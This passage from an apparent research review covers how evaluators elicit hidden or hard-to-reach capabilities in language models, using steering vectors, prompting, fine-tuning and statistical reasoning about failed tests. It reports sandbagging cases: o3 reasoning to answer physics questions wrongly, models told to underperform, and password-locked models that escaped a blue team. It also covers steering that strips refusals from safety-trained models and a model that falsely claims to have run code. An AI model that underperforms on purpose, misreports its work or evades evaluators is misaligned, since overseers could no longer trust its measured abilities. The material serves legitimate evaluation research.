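The means and variances describe the positions of the two groups along that direction. If the means are 2 apart and both variances are 0.25, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both variances are 4, d′ is 1 and they overlap substantially. An evaluator can calculate both measures from the library alone, before any steering, and treat low values as a warning that a failure may come from the vector.

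Better prompts for the examples did not solve the problem. Braun made vectors in seven ways, for instance by adding an instruction or five solved examples, and none was consistently best. Vectors for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but behaviours that were hard to steer with one version tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. A more flexible rule could fit such behaviours better, but it might also fit quirks of a small set of examples and fail on new inputs.

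### When a model's choice is readable but hard to steer

Examples can also contain enough information to identify a target but too little to steer toward it reliably. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose among tools such as a calculator, a translator or a weather service. For each tool, they averaged the activations from two or three example requests. They identified which tool a new request calls for by finding the average closest to that request's activations. To steer from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' averages to the model's activations.

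With 15 tools, there are 210 ways to steer from one tool to another. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the chosen tool's name in 56% to 78% of these cases. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of cases.

Wu and colleagues then built the averages from other kinds of example requests. Some were paraphrases, some were indirect or ambiguous, such as asking whether to bring a jacket to Oslo, and some were abbreviations unlike the original examples, such as "tokyo weather now". Each pair of numbers below shows how many of 30 readings and how many of 30 steering attempts succeeded.

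| Example requests | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 read, 28 steered | 30 read, 29 steered | 30 read, 22 steered |
| Paraphrased | 29 read, 30 steered | 30 read, 29 steered | 30 read, 22 steered |
| Abbreviated | 30 read, 19 steered | 30 read, 24 steered | 28 read, 18 steered |
| Indirect | 26 read, 21 steered | 28 read, 25 steered | 29 read, 17 steered |
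| Ambiguous | 26 read, 12 steered | 25 read, 15 steered | 26 read, 17 steered |

Abbreviating the examples barely hurt reading, but it made steering work less often in all three models. The two uses probably need different degrees of precision. Reading succeeds if the correct average is even slightly closer than the other 14, while steering needs a difference that points in a suitable direction and is large enough to change the output. The experiment used unusual examples but kept the same targets, so it shows how a poor library can weaken steering toward a familiar target.

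A separate program that saw only the text of a request identified the tool about as well as the researchers could from the model's activations, so the activations may reflect the topic of the request without showing that the model has selected a tool. Some models without instruction training seldom wrote the correct tool name, even though the researchers could read it from their activations.

Many steering failures came from the way the method works. Wu and colleagues made their main change at the last layer, where it can affect only the first token of the answer. Four of the tool names began with "get", so steering from `get_weather` toward `get_news` only made the model write "get", as it would have anyway, and it then finished the original name. Steering could not succeed in 45 of the 210 cases for this reason. In one test on Gemma 3 4B with eight examples per tool, it succeeded in 103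 of the 210 cases. When the researchers renamed the tools so that each name began differently, it succeeded in 182. The model and the number of examples were the same, so the lower score was weak evidence about what the model could do.

Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, found a similar gap between reading and steering in models that control robots. They could read features such as the speed of a robot's arm from the activations with a simple linear formula. But adding a vector along a fixed direction did not control the speed reliably, and attempts to raise it and to lower it often changed it in the same way. Their method learns to map activations from slow movements to activations from fast ones, and vice versa. It changed the speed in the intended direction in both models they tested.

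### What extrapolation depends on

A finite set of examples never determines by itself what lies beyond it. Suppose a method has seen the values 0, 1 and 2 at positions 0, 1 and 2. The rule y = x fits perfectly, but so does

y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number c. At position 4, the first rule gives 4. The second gives 16 if c = 0.5. More examples between 0 and 2 would rule out many such alternatives, but only an assumption about the form of the rule can connect them to position 4. KANSteer's curve and the straight direction differ in exactly this assumption, and neither is right for every concept.

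Extrapolation therefore requires the known and unknown targets to share some structure. For HyperSteer, this is the relation between a description and a change in the text, which is similar for legal terms and for mathematical notation. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of Gemma 2 with some layers removed, so it already contains much of what Gemma learned about language. In a small test with ten descriptions, starting from random weights instead lowered the held-out score only from 0.623 to 0.582. Most of the ability to handle new descriptions therefore seems to come from training on many others. A target that requires a long series of correct decisions may not share this structure, even if its description is just as short.

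More examples help mainly when they add variety that the method can use. HyperSteer improved as it trained on more targets, but Braun found that about 150 pairs were enough to give a stable vector for most behaviours, including ones that the vector steered badly. In the tool study, using the two original requests per tool produced 119 successful switches on Gemma 3 4B, while using all eight requests, some of them indirect, produced 103. Variety can therefore weaken a simple average, but it may help a method that learns how the vector should depend on the input or the description.

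A good test of extrapolation has to control how far the held-out targets are from the examples. Khayatan and colleagues did this in their robot experiments by testing new starting positions in familiar tasks, then new tasks from the same collection, then tasks from a different collection. A comparable test for HyperSteer would hold out all descriptions of one kind, such as those about programming, and compare the score on them with the score on descriptions held out at random.

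## What does a failure at an untested target show?

Suppose an evaluator has a library of examples that only show how to find faults in Python programs, and wants to know whether a model can find a fault in a program written in COBOL, a much older programming language. The evaluator puts the closest examples into the prompt, and the model gives a wrong answer. This failure has at least six possible explanations, and only the first is a limit on what the model can do.

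| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | It attempts the task but still fails with good COBOL examples, with other methods and after modest fine-tuning |
| The library lacks a useful exemplar | A few added COBOL examples, with different faults, turn failure into success |
| The method missed a useful exemplar, or the exemplar had no effect | The library contains one, and the model succeeds when the evaluator selects it by hand or uses it in another way |
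| The model declined or held back | The transcript contains a refusal, or reasoning about giving a wrong answer on purpose |
| The attempt stopped too early | The success rate is still rising at the limit on time or text |
| The test was faulty | The answer key is wrong, a tool is broken, or competent people fail too |

### What the record of an attempt can reveal

Reading the transcripts is often the easiest way to find refusals, broken tools and wrong answer keys. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a model handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They looked for tasks that almost no model passed and tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, since a lack of ability would not normally produce that pattern.

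They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks a model passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is about 10.4 tasks out of 50 before and 10 out of 25 after, so the 13 models almost never passed a faulty task all five times. Their failures on those tasks are very weak evidence about their ability, but the models might also have failed corrected versions.

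Kirgis and colleagues also list refusals that evaluators scored as failures, including cases where a model stopped engaging without explanation. In another case they cite, OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would count against it. A model could also underperform deliberately without writing down a reason, so a transcript that shows no such reasoning is only weak evidence that the model tried its best.

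An evaluator has to vary the limit to find out whether an attempt stopped too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models from 2025 and 2026 far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, scores rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test, a similar increase added only 0.3 points.

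They measured how fast the score y was still rising at the budget cap as

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, its growth rate g is about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues called growth below 1 point weak. On a set of cybersecurity challenges, all ten models tested were still growing faster than that at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget were underestimates. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its limit or the setup may have kept it from using the extra tokens well.

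A model that runs out of tokens might still have failed with a larger budget. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, another set of cybersecurity challenges. A much larger budget barely improved its success rate, which suggests it was using the tokens unproductively.

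Evaluators can also dismiss too many failures as spurious. METR's *autonomy evals guide* recommends correcting failures that are easy to fix, but warns that treating a real failure as spurious leads evaluators to overestimate what the model can do.

### How much one failure should change a belief

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let s be the detection rate, the chance that the method succeeds if the capability is present. A failure can come about in two ways. The model may have the capability and the method may miss it, which has probability p(1 − s), or the model may lack the capability, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that the capability is present after a failure is therefore

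p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

If 50 of 100 models have the capability (p = 0.5) and the detection rate is 0.9, five capable models fail, along with all 50 that lack the capability. Of these 55 failing models, 9% have the capability. If the detection rate is 0.2, 40 capable models fail, and 44% of the 90 failing models have the capability, so a failure only lowers the evaluator's estimate from 50% to 44%.

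Repeating the test helps if the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The term (1 − s) then becomes (1 − s)ⁿ for n failures. At s = 0.2, a capable model would fail ten times in a row only 11% of the time, so ten independent failures bring the probability that the model is capable down to about 10%.

Ten attempts with the same library may all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the library contains a useful exemplar for the target. If it does, each attempt on a capable model succeeds 80% of the time, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails. The detection rate for one attempt is still 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. But the chance that a capable model fails ten times is now

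0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

The probability that the capability is present falls only slightly, from 44% after one failure to 43% after ten, and a thousand more failures would leave it at 43%. If the evaluator already knows that the exemplar is missing, even the first failure does not change the probability.

Intermediate cases are common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics to estimate how many independent trials a set of related ones is worth:

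effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of trials, m is the number in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Ten related attempts with ρ = 0.1 give about as much information as 5.3 independent ones, and with ρ = 1 they give only as much as one. Kaur applies the same reasoning to red teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial.

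A model without the capability may also pass by luck. If q₁ is the chance of passing with the capability and q₀ the chance without it, a failure multiplies the odds that the capability is present by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), a ratio that Kaur uses for tests of harmful behaviour. If the probability that the capability is present was 50% before the test, a failure lowers it to 10% when q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, but only to 40% when q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85. A high pass rate among capable models is therefore not enough to make a failure informative.

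### Why the detection rate is usually unknown

The detection rate tends to fall as a target gets farther from the library. Stored examples convey less of what a distant target requires. Python examples, for instance, may show a model how to report a fault in a COBOL program without helping it detect the fault. A retriever trained to match familiar tasks is also more likely to pick the wrong examples. The builders chose a steering vector's layer and strength on targets they had examples for, so those settings may not suit a distant target.

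To measure the detection rate at a target, the evaluator needs a model known to have the capability there. If the evaluator already knew this about the model under test, the test would be unnecessary. So the evaluator usually has to take the detection rate from other targets or other models, and argue that it also applies to the model and target being tested.

The theoretical model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) includes a case where the detection rate drops to 0.1 above a certain level of danger, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to build tests above that level. In two scenarios with different detection rates below that level, the chance of never noticing that a system had crossed the danger threshold was about 10% in one and about 40% in the other.

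Using a best guess for the detection rate can make repeated failures look much more convincing than they are. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The average is 0.5, and ten independent failures at a known rate of 0.5 would reduce the probability that the capability is present from 50% to 0.1%. But if the rate is 0.1, a capable model fails ten times in a row 35% of the time. When both possible rates are included, the probability after ten failures is about 15%, because the failures are evidence partly that the model is incapable and partly that the method is poor.

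### Separating reach from skill

An overall score can hide the stage at which an attempt failed. In a robot experiment, *VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) scored separately whether the robot went for the right object and whether it then completed the task.

The robot ran on a model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The researchers had trained this model on 28 demonstrations of putting cables into a bag, and they left its weights unchanged during the experiment. Their library contained one successful run. A second model identified the distances that mattered in this run, such as the distance from the gripper to the cable. During a new attempt, the method adjusted the planned movements so that the corresponding distances changed in the same way.

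For the main comparison, they put a cable, a banana and a spoon on the table and named one of them in the instruction.

| Outcome | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the named object | 13 of 24 (54.2%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |
| Put the named object in the bag | 8 of 24 (33.3%) | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Success once it went for the named object | 8 of 13 (62%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

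Steering nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, but once the robot had gone for the right object, its success rate hardly changed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from choosing the right object, not from handling it better. The last row is only a rough comparison because it rests on few trials, and more than half of the 13 in the first column involved the banana. Bucker and colleagues conclude that steering changes which existing movements the model uses but doesn't supply a missing skill.

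The remaining failures aren't all evidence of missing skill either, because steering too strongly can disturb the robot's grip. An evaluator could test this by turning the steering off just before the robot closes its gripper.

Evaluators can divide a language model's task in a similar way. In the COBOL example, the evaluator could score separately whether the model looks for a fault, whether it finds the right line and whether its repair works. A failure is weak evidence about the model's ability to find faults if the model never starts looking, and stronger evidence if it explains what each line does but misses the error.

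### Success at different distances

Bucker and colleagues also moved the cable to 16 positions and made three attempts at each. They measured, in standard deviations, how far each position was from the cable positions in the model's training data.

| Distance from training positions | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2 to 4.5 | 8 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
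| More than 4.5 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

A plot like this shows where a method still works and whether a failure at the target fits a general decline. At middle distances, the steered robot succeeded more than twice as often as the unsteered one, so many of the unsteered failures there did not reflect the limit of what the model could do. If a method fails at one target but succeeds at targets all around it, something about that target is probably the problem. We learn almost nothing from a failure at the target if success has already dropped to zero well before it.

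The 12 failures at the far positions could be due to distance from the training data or distance from the library. The stored run came from the standard setup, so positions far from the training data were probably also far from the library. Adding a successful run from a far position to the library would help separate the two explanations. The transcripts show that the steered arm still reached a point above the cable in failed attempts, which suggests that grasping was the problem.

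### Checks that make a failure more informative

The most useful check is a positive control, a test on a capability the model is known to have. For the COBOL question, the evaluator might test fault-finding in Fortran, another old language, if the model has found Fortran faults in earlier work. The library should contain no Fortran examples, so that the control is about as far from it as the target is. If the method fails on Fortran too, its failure on COBOL is little evidence that the model can't find COBOL faults.

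Success on a few controls still leaves the detection rate uncertain. Five successes in five independent controls are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as low as 55%, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a failure at the target would lower the probability of the capability only from 50% to 31%. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models with a known capability, but almost none report how often their procedure detects it. The capability can also be easier to elicit from a reference model than from the model under test, especially if the latter recognises tests and behaves differently in them. *The Elicitation Game* and similar experiments measure detection rates by hiding abilities in models.

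A second check is to add examples for the target and see whether the results change. Codex wrote far more programs correctly once the library contained eight examples that combined both subjects. If COBOL examples help, the evaluator should also try examples with the same layout but no useful information about faults. An equal improvement would mean that the model mainly needed to know what kind of answer to give. If neither set helps, a missing example becomes a less likely explanation for the failure, but the model might still be unable to use examples.

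An evaluator can also test whether one part of the method is causing failures by replacing it with a perfect version. In Bucker and colleagues' simulations, average success on changed tasks and positions was 26.3% without steering. With steering, it was 37.5% when they gave the method the exact identity and location of every object, and about 24.7% when the method had to recognise the objects from images. Both steering tests used the same stored runs and robot model, so errors in recognising objects must have caused the difference between them.

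Trying a second method helps most if it fails for different reasons. Suppose one method has a detection rate of 0.6 and another 0.5. If their misses are independent, both miss a capable model 20% of the time, and two failures reduce the probability of the capability from 50% to 17%. If the second method uses the same exemplars and misses everything the first one does, the probability falls to 29%, the same as after the first failure alone. For the COBOL task, a plain instruction to trace the program line by line is a better complement to the library than a steering vector made from the same Python examples. Sampling many answers, which worked well for Chang and colleagues, can reveal a rare success, but all the samples share the same prompt.

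### What fine-tuning can and cannot settle

Fine-tuning on the target can avoid several of the problems because it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt or vector. But if the model then succeeds, the training may have either brought out an existing capability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can look identical before training and that performance can improve in both.

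They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ measures, in bits, how unexpected the i-th training answer is to the model just before it trains on that answer. L is the average of the same measure over new answers after training. An answer the model gives probability 1/2 counts as 1 bit, and one it gives probability 1/4 counts as 2 bits.

Suppose two models see four training examples. The first model's losses on the answers are 5, 1, 1 and 1 bits, and the second's are 5, 4, 3 and 2. Both end with an average loss of 1 bit on new answers. The total excess over that average is 4 bits for the first model and 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 bits for the second, although both started and finished at the same level. The smaller excess fits better with a capability the model already had. It isn't proof, because a single example can resolve a lot of uncertainty about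 a general rule. Early gains can also come from learning the answer format, as Donoway and colleagues note.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the training by updating only a random fraction of the trainable weights. They divide the resulting score by the score after updating all of them. They then compute the same ratio for behaviours the model isn't thought to have, or for models that lack the behaviour.

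One experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, although a large automated search had found prompts that did. Training 5% of the weights on examples of the behaviour produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. For two control behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. When too many weights were trained, the difference between this behaviour and the controls disappeared, so an evaluator who used only full fine-tuning would have missed it.

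The method also separated five models built to have hidden behaviours from control models, which ten attacks based on the wording of the prompt or the start of the reply had failed to do. When the researchers compared behaviours within each of the five models, the method identified the hidden behaviour in four of them. But these behaviours were tendencies that all the models could show. Kane and colleagues did not test whether limited training can reveal a hidden ability, such as finding faults in COBOL, though it plausibly could.

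A failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence than a failure with prompts alone, but it isn't conclusive. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), training can fail to bring out an ability because the demonstrations suit the model poorly, or because the training doesn't converge or carry over to new cases. The evaluator can again use a positive control, by checking whether the same amount of training brings out a comparable ability that the model is known to have.

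### When a success misleads

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a success and assume that if a steering vector produces a behaviour, some prompt could too. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that prompts almost certainly can't produce every internal state that steering can. The title refers to surjective functions, whose outputs cover every point in the space under consideration.

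Prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can all be listed. Each prompt produces one set of activations at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and steering moves the activations away from their original point. For almost all settings of the model's weights, no prompt produces the new point. This also holds for vectors made in the usual way from contrasting examples. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activations exactly, the steered activations almost certainly differ from that prompt's again at the next token.

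The theorem concerns exact states, so it supports only limited conclusions about behaviour. A random number between 0 and 1 has zero chance of having exactly three decimal places, but it is always within 0.0005 of a number that does. Similarly, a prompt might produce a state close to the steered one, or produce the same behaviour through a very different state. The proof also doesn't account for the rounding of numbers in real computers, although the researchers' tests on a model with heavily rounded weights gave similar results.

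Their experiments show that different states can lead to similar behaviour. They used vectors to stop small models from refusing harmful requests, then tried to get the same result by filling the prompt with examples of compliance. With 32 or 64 examples, a 1-billion-parameter model refused much less often, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than they had been without examples.

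Prompting and steering can also give very different results. Mishra and colleagues tested 572 harmful requests on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model complied with 3.8% of them normally, 92.8% when the researchers forced its reply to begin with "Here", and 99.0% under steering. A version with extra training to resist attacks complied with 0% normally, 0% with "Here" and 91.0% under steering. The researchers detected compliance by searching for certain phrases, so these figures don't measure how useful the answers were. For the resistant model, the steering result shows that people with access to the weights could remove its refusals. It doesn't show that an ordinary user could, though prompts other than "Here" might still work.

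Examples can cause a similar mistake by supplying the answer. If an added COBOL example contains the same fault as the test program, the model may copy the repair. Suppose that, with the examples, 90% of models with the capability succeed and 60% of models without it also succeed. If the capability was 50% likely to be present before the test, a success raises that probability only to 60%. The evaluator can estimate the success rate without the capability by giving the same examples to a model known to lack it. The evaluator can also change the test program so that copying the repair from the example produces a wrong answer.

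### Can any failure count as evidence?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't set upper limits on what a system can do, because further training, better tools or new ways of interacting with it might succeed where earlier attempts failed. This is close to the view that no failure can count against a capability, since the method could always be at fault. The paper cites a cybersecurity test in which new tools, from an effort called Project Naptime, let the same model exploit 71% of the vulnerabilities at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

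A failure doesn't prove that the capability is absent if the detection rate is below 1. But it is evidence of absence whenever capable models are less likely to fail than incapable ones. With a detection rate of 0.9, a failure lowers the probability that the capability is present from 50% to 9%.

A test with no harmful outputs can provide strong evidence about a common behaviour but almost none about a rare one, as Kaur calculates. Suppose a model produces harmful output in response to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and both rates are equally likely at first. If 520 independent prompts produce no harm, the probability of the higher rate falls to about 7%. If the possible rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 49%.

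Evaluators can also improve the evidence without running more prompts. If a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fails, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts all failing in a test for a success rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05%. These rates are hypothetical, and Kaur stresses that evaluators need to measure both.

The objection is more persuasive if the question is whether any conceivable method could succeed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a model's performance can always be improved somehow, so elicitation has no clear end point. An evaluator can make the question easier to answer by limiting it to a stated effort, such as a month of work with fine-tuning and a given token budget. Failure to find the COBOL fault would then be fairly strong evidence if the same effort had uncovered 18 of 20 comparable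 faults in other old languages, but weak evidence if nobody had tried the method outside Python.

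## How often do elicitation methods miss what is known to be there?

Much of the evidence on detection rates comes from models in which researchers deliberately hid an ability but kept a way to restore it.

### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid models' abilities behind a password by fine-tuning them to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For the programming task, they locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model so that it wrote programs about as badly as the much smaller Pythia 1B unless the prompt contained the password.

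An elicitation method then has to bring the ability back without the password. The share of the hidden performance that it recovers is

R = (e − a) / (b − a)

where a is the score without the password, b is the score with it, and e is the score after elicitation. If a model scores 30% when locked and 60% when unlocked, a method that gets it to 54% has recovered 80% of the difference. Turning such shares into a detection rate also requires a decision about how much recovery counts as success.

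Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden performance from very few examples. In programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. In a fourth task, explaining what is wrong with a program, scores never reached the level achieved with the password.

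The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, as demonstrations. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the level they reached with the password, and adding more of these answers did not close the gap. An evaluator would face the same problem when testing for an ability that no available expert can demonstrate.

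If nobody can demonstrate a task but a program can check the answers, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and so produced few correct answers to reward. One of the methods sampled 640 answers per round. A round of that size has a 47% chance of containing a correct answer if the locked model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and a 0.6% chance if it is right once in 100,000.

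### A harder lock

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more methods and added a lock that is harder to remove. The new lock uses circuit breaking, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal representations, in this case when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from models with either lock, but activation steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from models with the new lock. An evaluator who used only steering vectors would have missed abilities that a suitable prompt or fine-tuning could recover.

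Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests on both kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. Adding random noise to the weights is meant to disrupt the hiding without destroying the ability.

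| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, chat model | Circuit breaking, base model | Circuit breaking, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

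If any score above 45% counts as a success, prefilling elicited the ability in three of the four models, five examples did so in two, and each kind of fine-tuning did so in one. In the base model with circuit breaking, five examples left accuracy close to guessing, while prefilling raised it to 60.8%. The model could answer many of the questions, so its low score with examples came from the method.

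Fine-tuning did worse here than in the earlier password experiments, probably because it used few demonstrations on a kind of question that needs many. No method in the study got the circuit-broken chat model above 40%. *The Elicitation Game* had recovered abilities from circuit-broken models with prompts, so the two prompting methods in the new tests may have been the wrong ones for this model.

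Niyigaba and colleagues also told four ordinary models to underperform on a test of general knowledge, then tried to recover their normal performance.

| Model | No elicitation | Five examples | Prefilling | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 30.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 67.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 42.3% | 60.1% |
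| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 27.8% | 74.5% |

Five examples raised Qwen3's score by 46 points but lowered Mistral's by 9. The questions and the method of hiding the ability were the same for both models, so a detection rate measured on Qwen3 would have been badly wrong for Mistral. Fine-tuning helped all four models, but it helped Qwen3 less than the five examples did.

Access to a model's internals can make examples more effective. The researchers compared activity in the models' attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, when the models answered honestly and when they deliberately underperformed. They then switched off a small share of the heads whose connections had weakened most. With five examples, this raised Llama's score from 20.0% to 47.1%. The method needs a condition in which the model answers honestly, and evaluators may not have one for a model they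 don't trust.

### Finding out which models hold back

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, removed this advantage in a contest led by the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging.

Two of the five models performed below their ability. Without its password, a model called Cedar imitated the weaker Llama 3.1 8B on many kinds of tasks, while a model called Oak did so only on hacking exercises. The other three performed as well as they could, but the red team gave them features that might look suspicious, such as a habit of using double negatives.

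The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and looking for signs of deception in the activations. It classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and Oak, and cleared Cedar. Prompts had improved Cedar's scores less than those of some honest models. Cedar's activations did show signs of deception, but the blue team didn't trust this evidence enough to act on it.

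In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct demonstration of a task raised its score on that task above its password level, so the team now identified Cedar correctly. But the team changed its mind about Oak and cleared it, because training Oak on other tasks had not improved its hacking score. The team had not had time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, and later analysis found that one hacking demonstration would have raised that score by about 35 percentage points.

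Training on other tasks did work for Cedar. A demonstration of a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, presumably because its sandbagging covered many tasks and one demonstration weakened all of it. So whether a demonstration of one task recovers performance on another depends on how the model hides its abilities, which an evaluator doesn't know in advance.

Recovering hidden performance was also easier than proving that a model had hidden it. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so an improvement doesn't show that a model was holding back. Oak's password added only 13 points on the hacking exercises, so most of the 35-point gain must have come from something other than undoing the lock.

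The result also depended on how hard the red team tried. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team raised no false alarms, caught one of the two sandbagging models and was moderately suspicious of the other. Taylor and colleagues say ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

### Is installed hiding like a natural gap?

Two differences suggest that fine-tuning could be less effective at eliciting naturally hidden abilities than abilities locked by training. Natural abilities may stay hidden for reasons that depend on context in more complicated ways than the simple rule trained into a locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that they had trained their models to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made those abilities easier to elicit than natural ones.

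Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether locks are easy to remove because they are added late. They trained small models on an artificial task, some with the lock from the start and others with the lock added afterwards. The models locked from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. That was still a small number, so adding the lock late only partly explains why it is easy to remove.

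Prompting may work better on natural gaps than on locks. Many of the failures in ELICIT's tests seem to have come from models that had learned some answers but didn't give them in a usable form. A clear instruction can fix that, and nobody has trained the model to ignore it, whereas a circuit-broken model is designed to resist elicitation. Rates measured on locked models could therefore be too high or too low for natural gaps, depending on the method.

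Eliciting a locked capability is also a different problem from eliciting one that an example library doesn't cover. A locked model usually has enough information about what the evaluator wants, and elicitation only has to stop the suppression. When a library has no example of a target, the model may lack that information. A method could therefore remove locks well and still fail on targets that its examples don't cover.

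How often a method succeeds also depends on how well the knowledge is hidden. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on a model whose hidden knowledge comes out after a few prompts doesn't show that the method is strong, because such a model is a weak test.

### Rare behaviours with a known frequency

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, avoid locks by studying rare behaviours that a model shows on its own. They collected 50 million short responses from Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, to each of 20 ordinary user questions, or one billion in total. A program then checked every response for seven behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. This gave a precise estimate of how often each behaviour occurs for each question.

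The benchmark has 21 tasks, each pairing a behaviour with a question. Without elicitation, the behaviours occur in anywhere from about 1 in 100,000 responses to 1 in 10. To pass, a method must make the behaviour appear in at least 10% of 1,024 new responses. In the rarest swearing task, the model swears about once in 56,000 responses, so 1,000 ordinary responses would have a 1.8% chance of containing an example. A method that just meets the 10% threshold would produce one within 44 responses 99% of the time.

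Producing the behaviour isn't enough if the examples are unlike those the model would produce by itself. Xun and colleagues therefore compare two distributions over responses that show the behaviour, p for the original model and q for the steered one:

coverage error = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

realism error = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

The coverage error is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large if steering rarely produces responses typical of the original model. The realism error is the reverse divergence, which is large if steering often produces responses the original model would almost never give. Both are zero if the distributions are identical. Coverage here refers to the different forms of one behaviour, not to the range of targets in a library.

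Suppose 49.5% of a model's natural swearing is jokes, 49.5% is quoted speech and 1% is gibberish. The table compares two steering methods, treating each kind of swearing as a single response.

| | Jokes | Quoted speech | Gibberish | Coverage error | Realism error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Method A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
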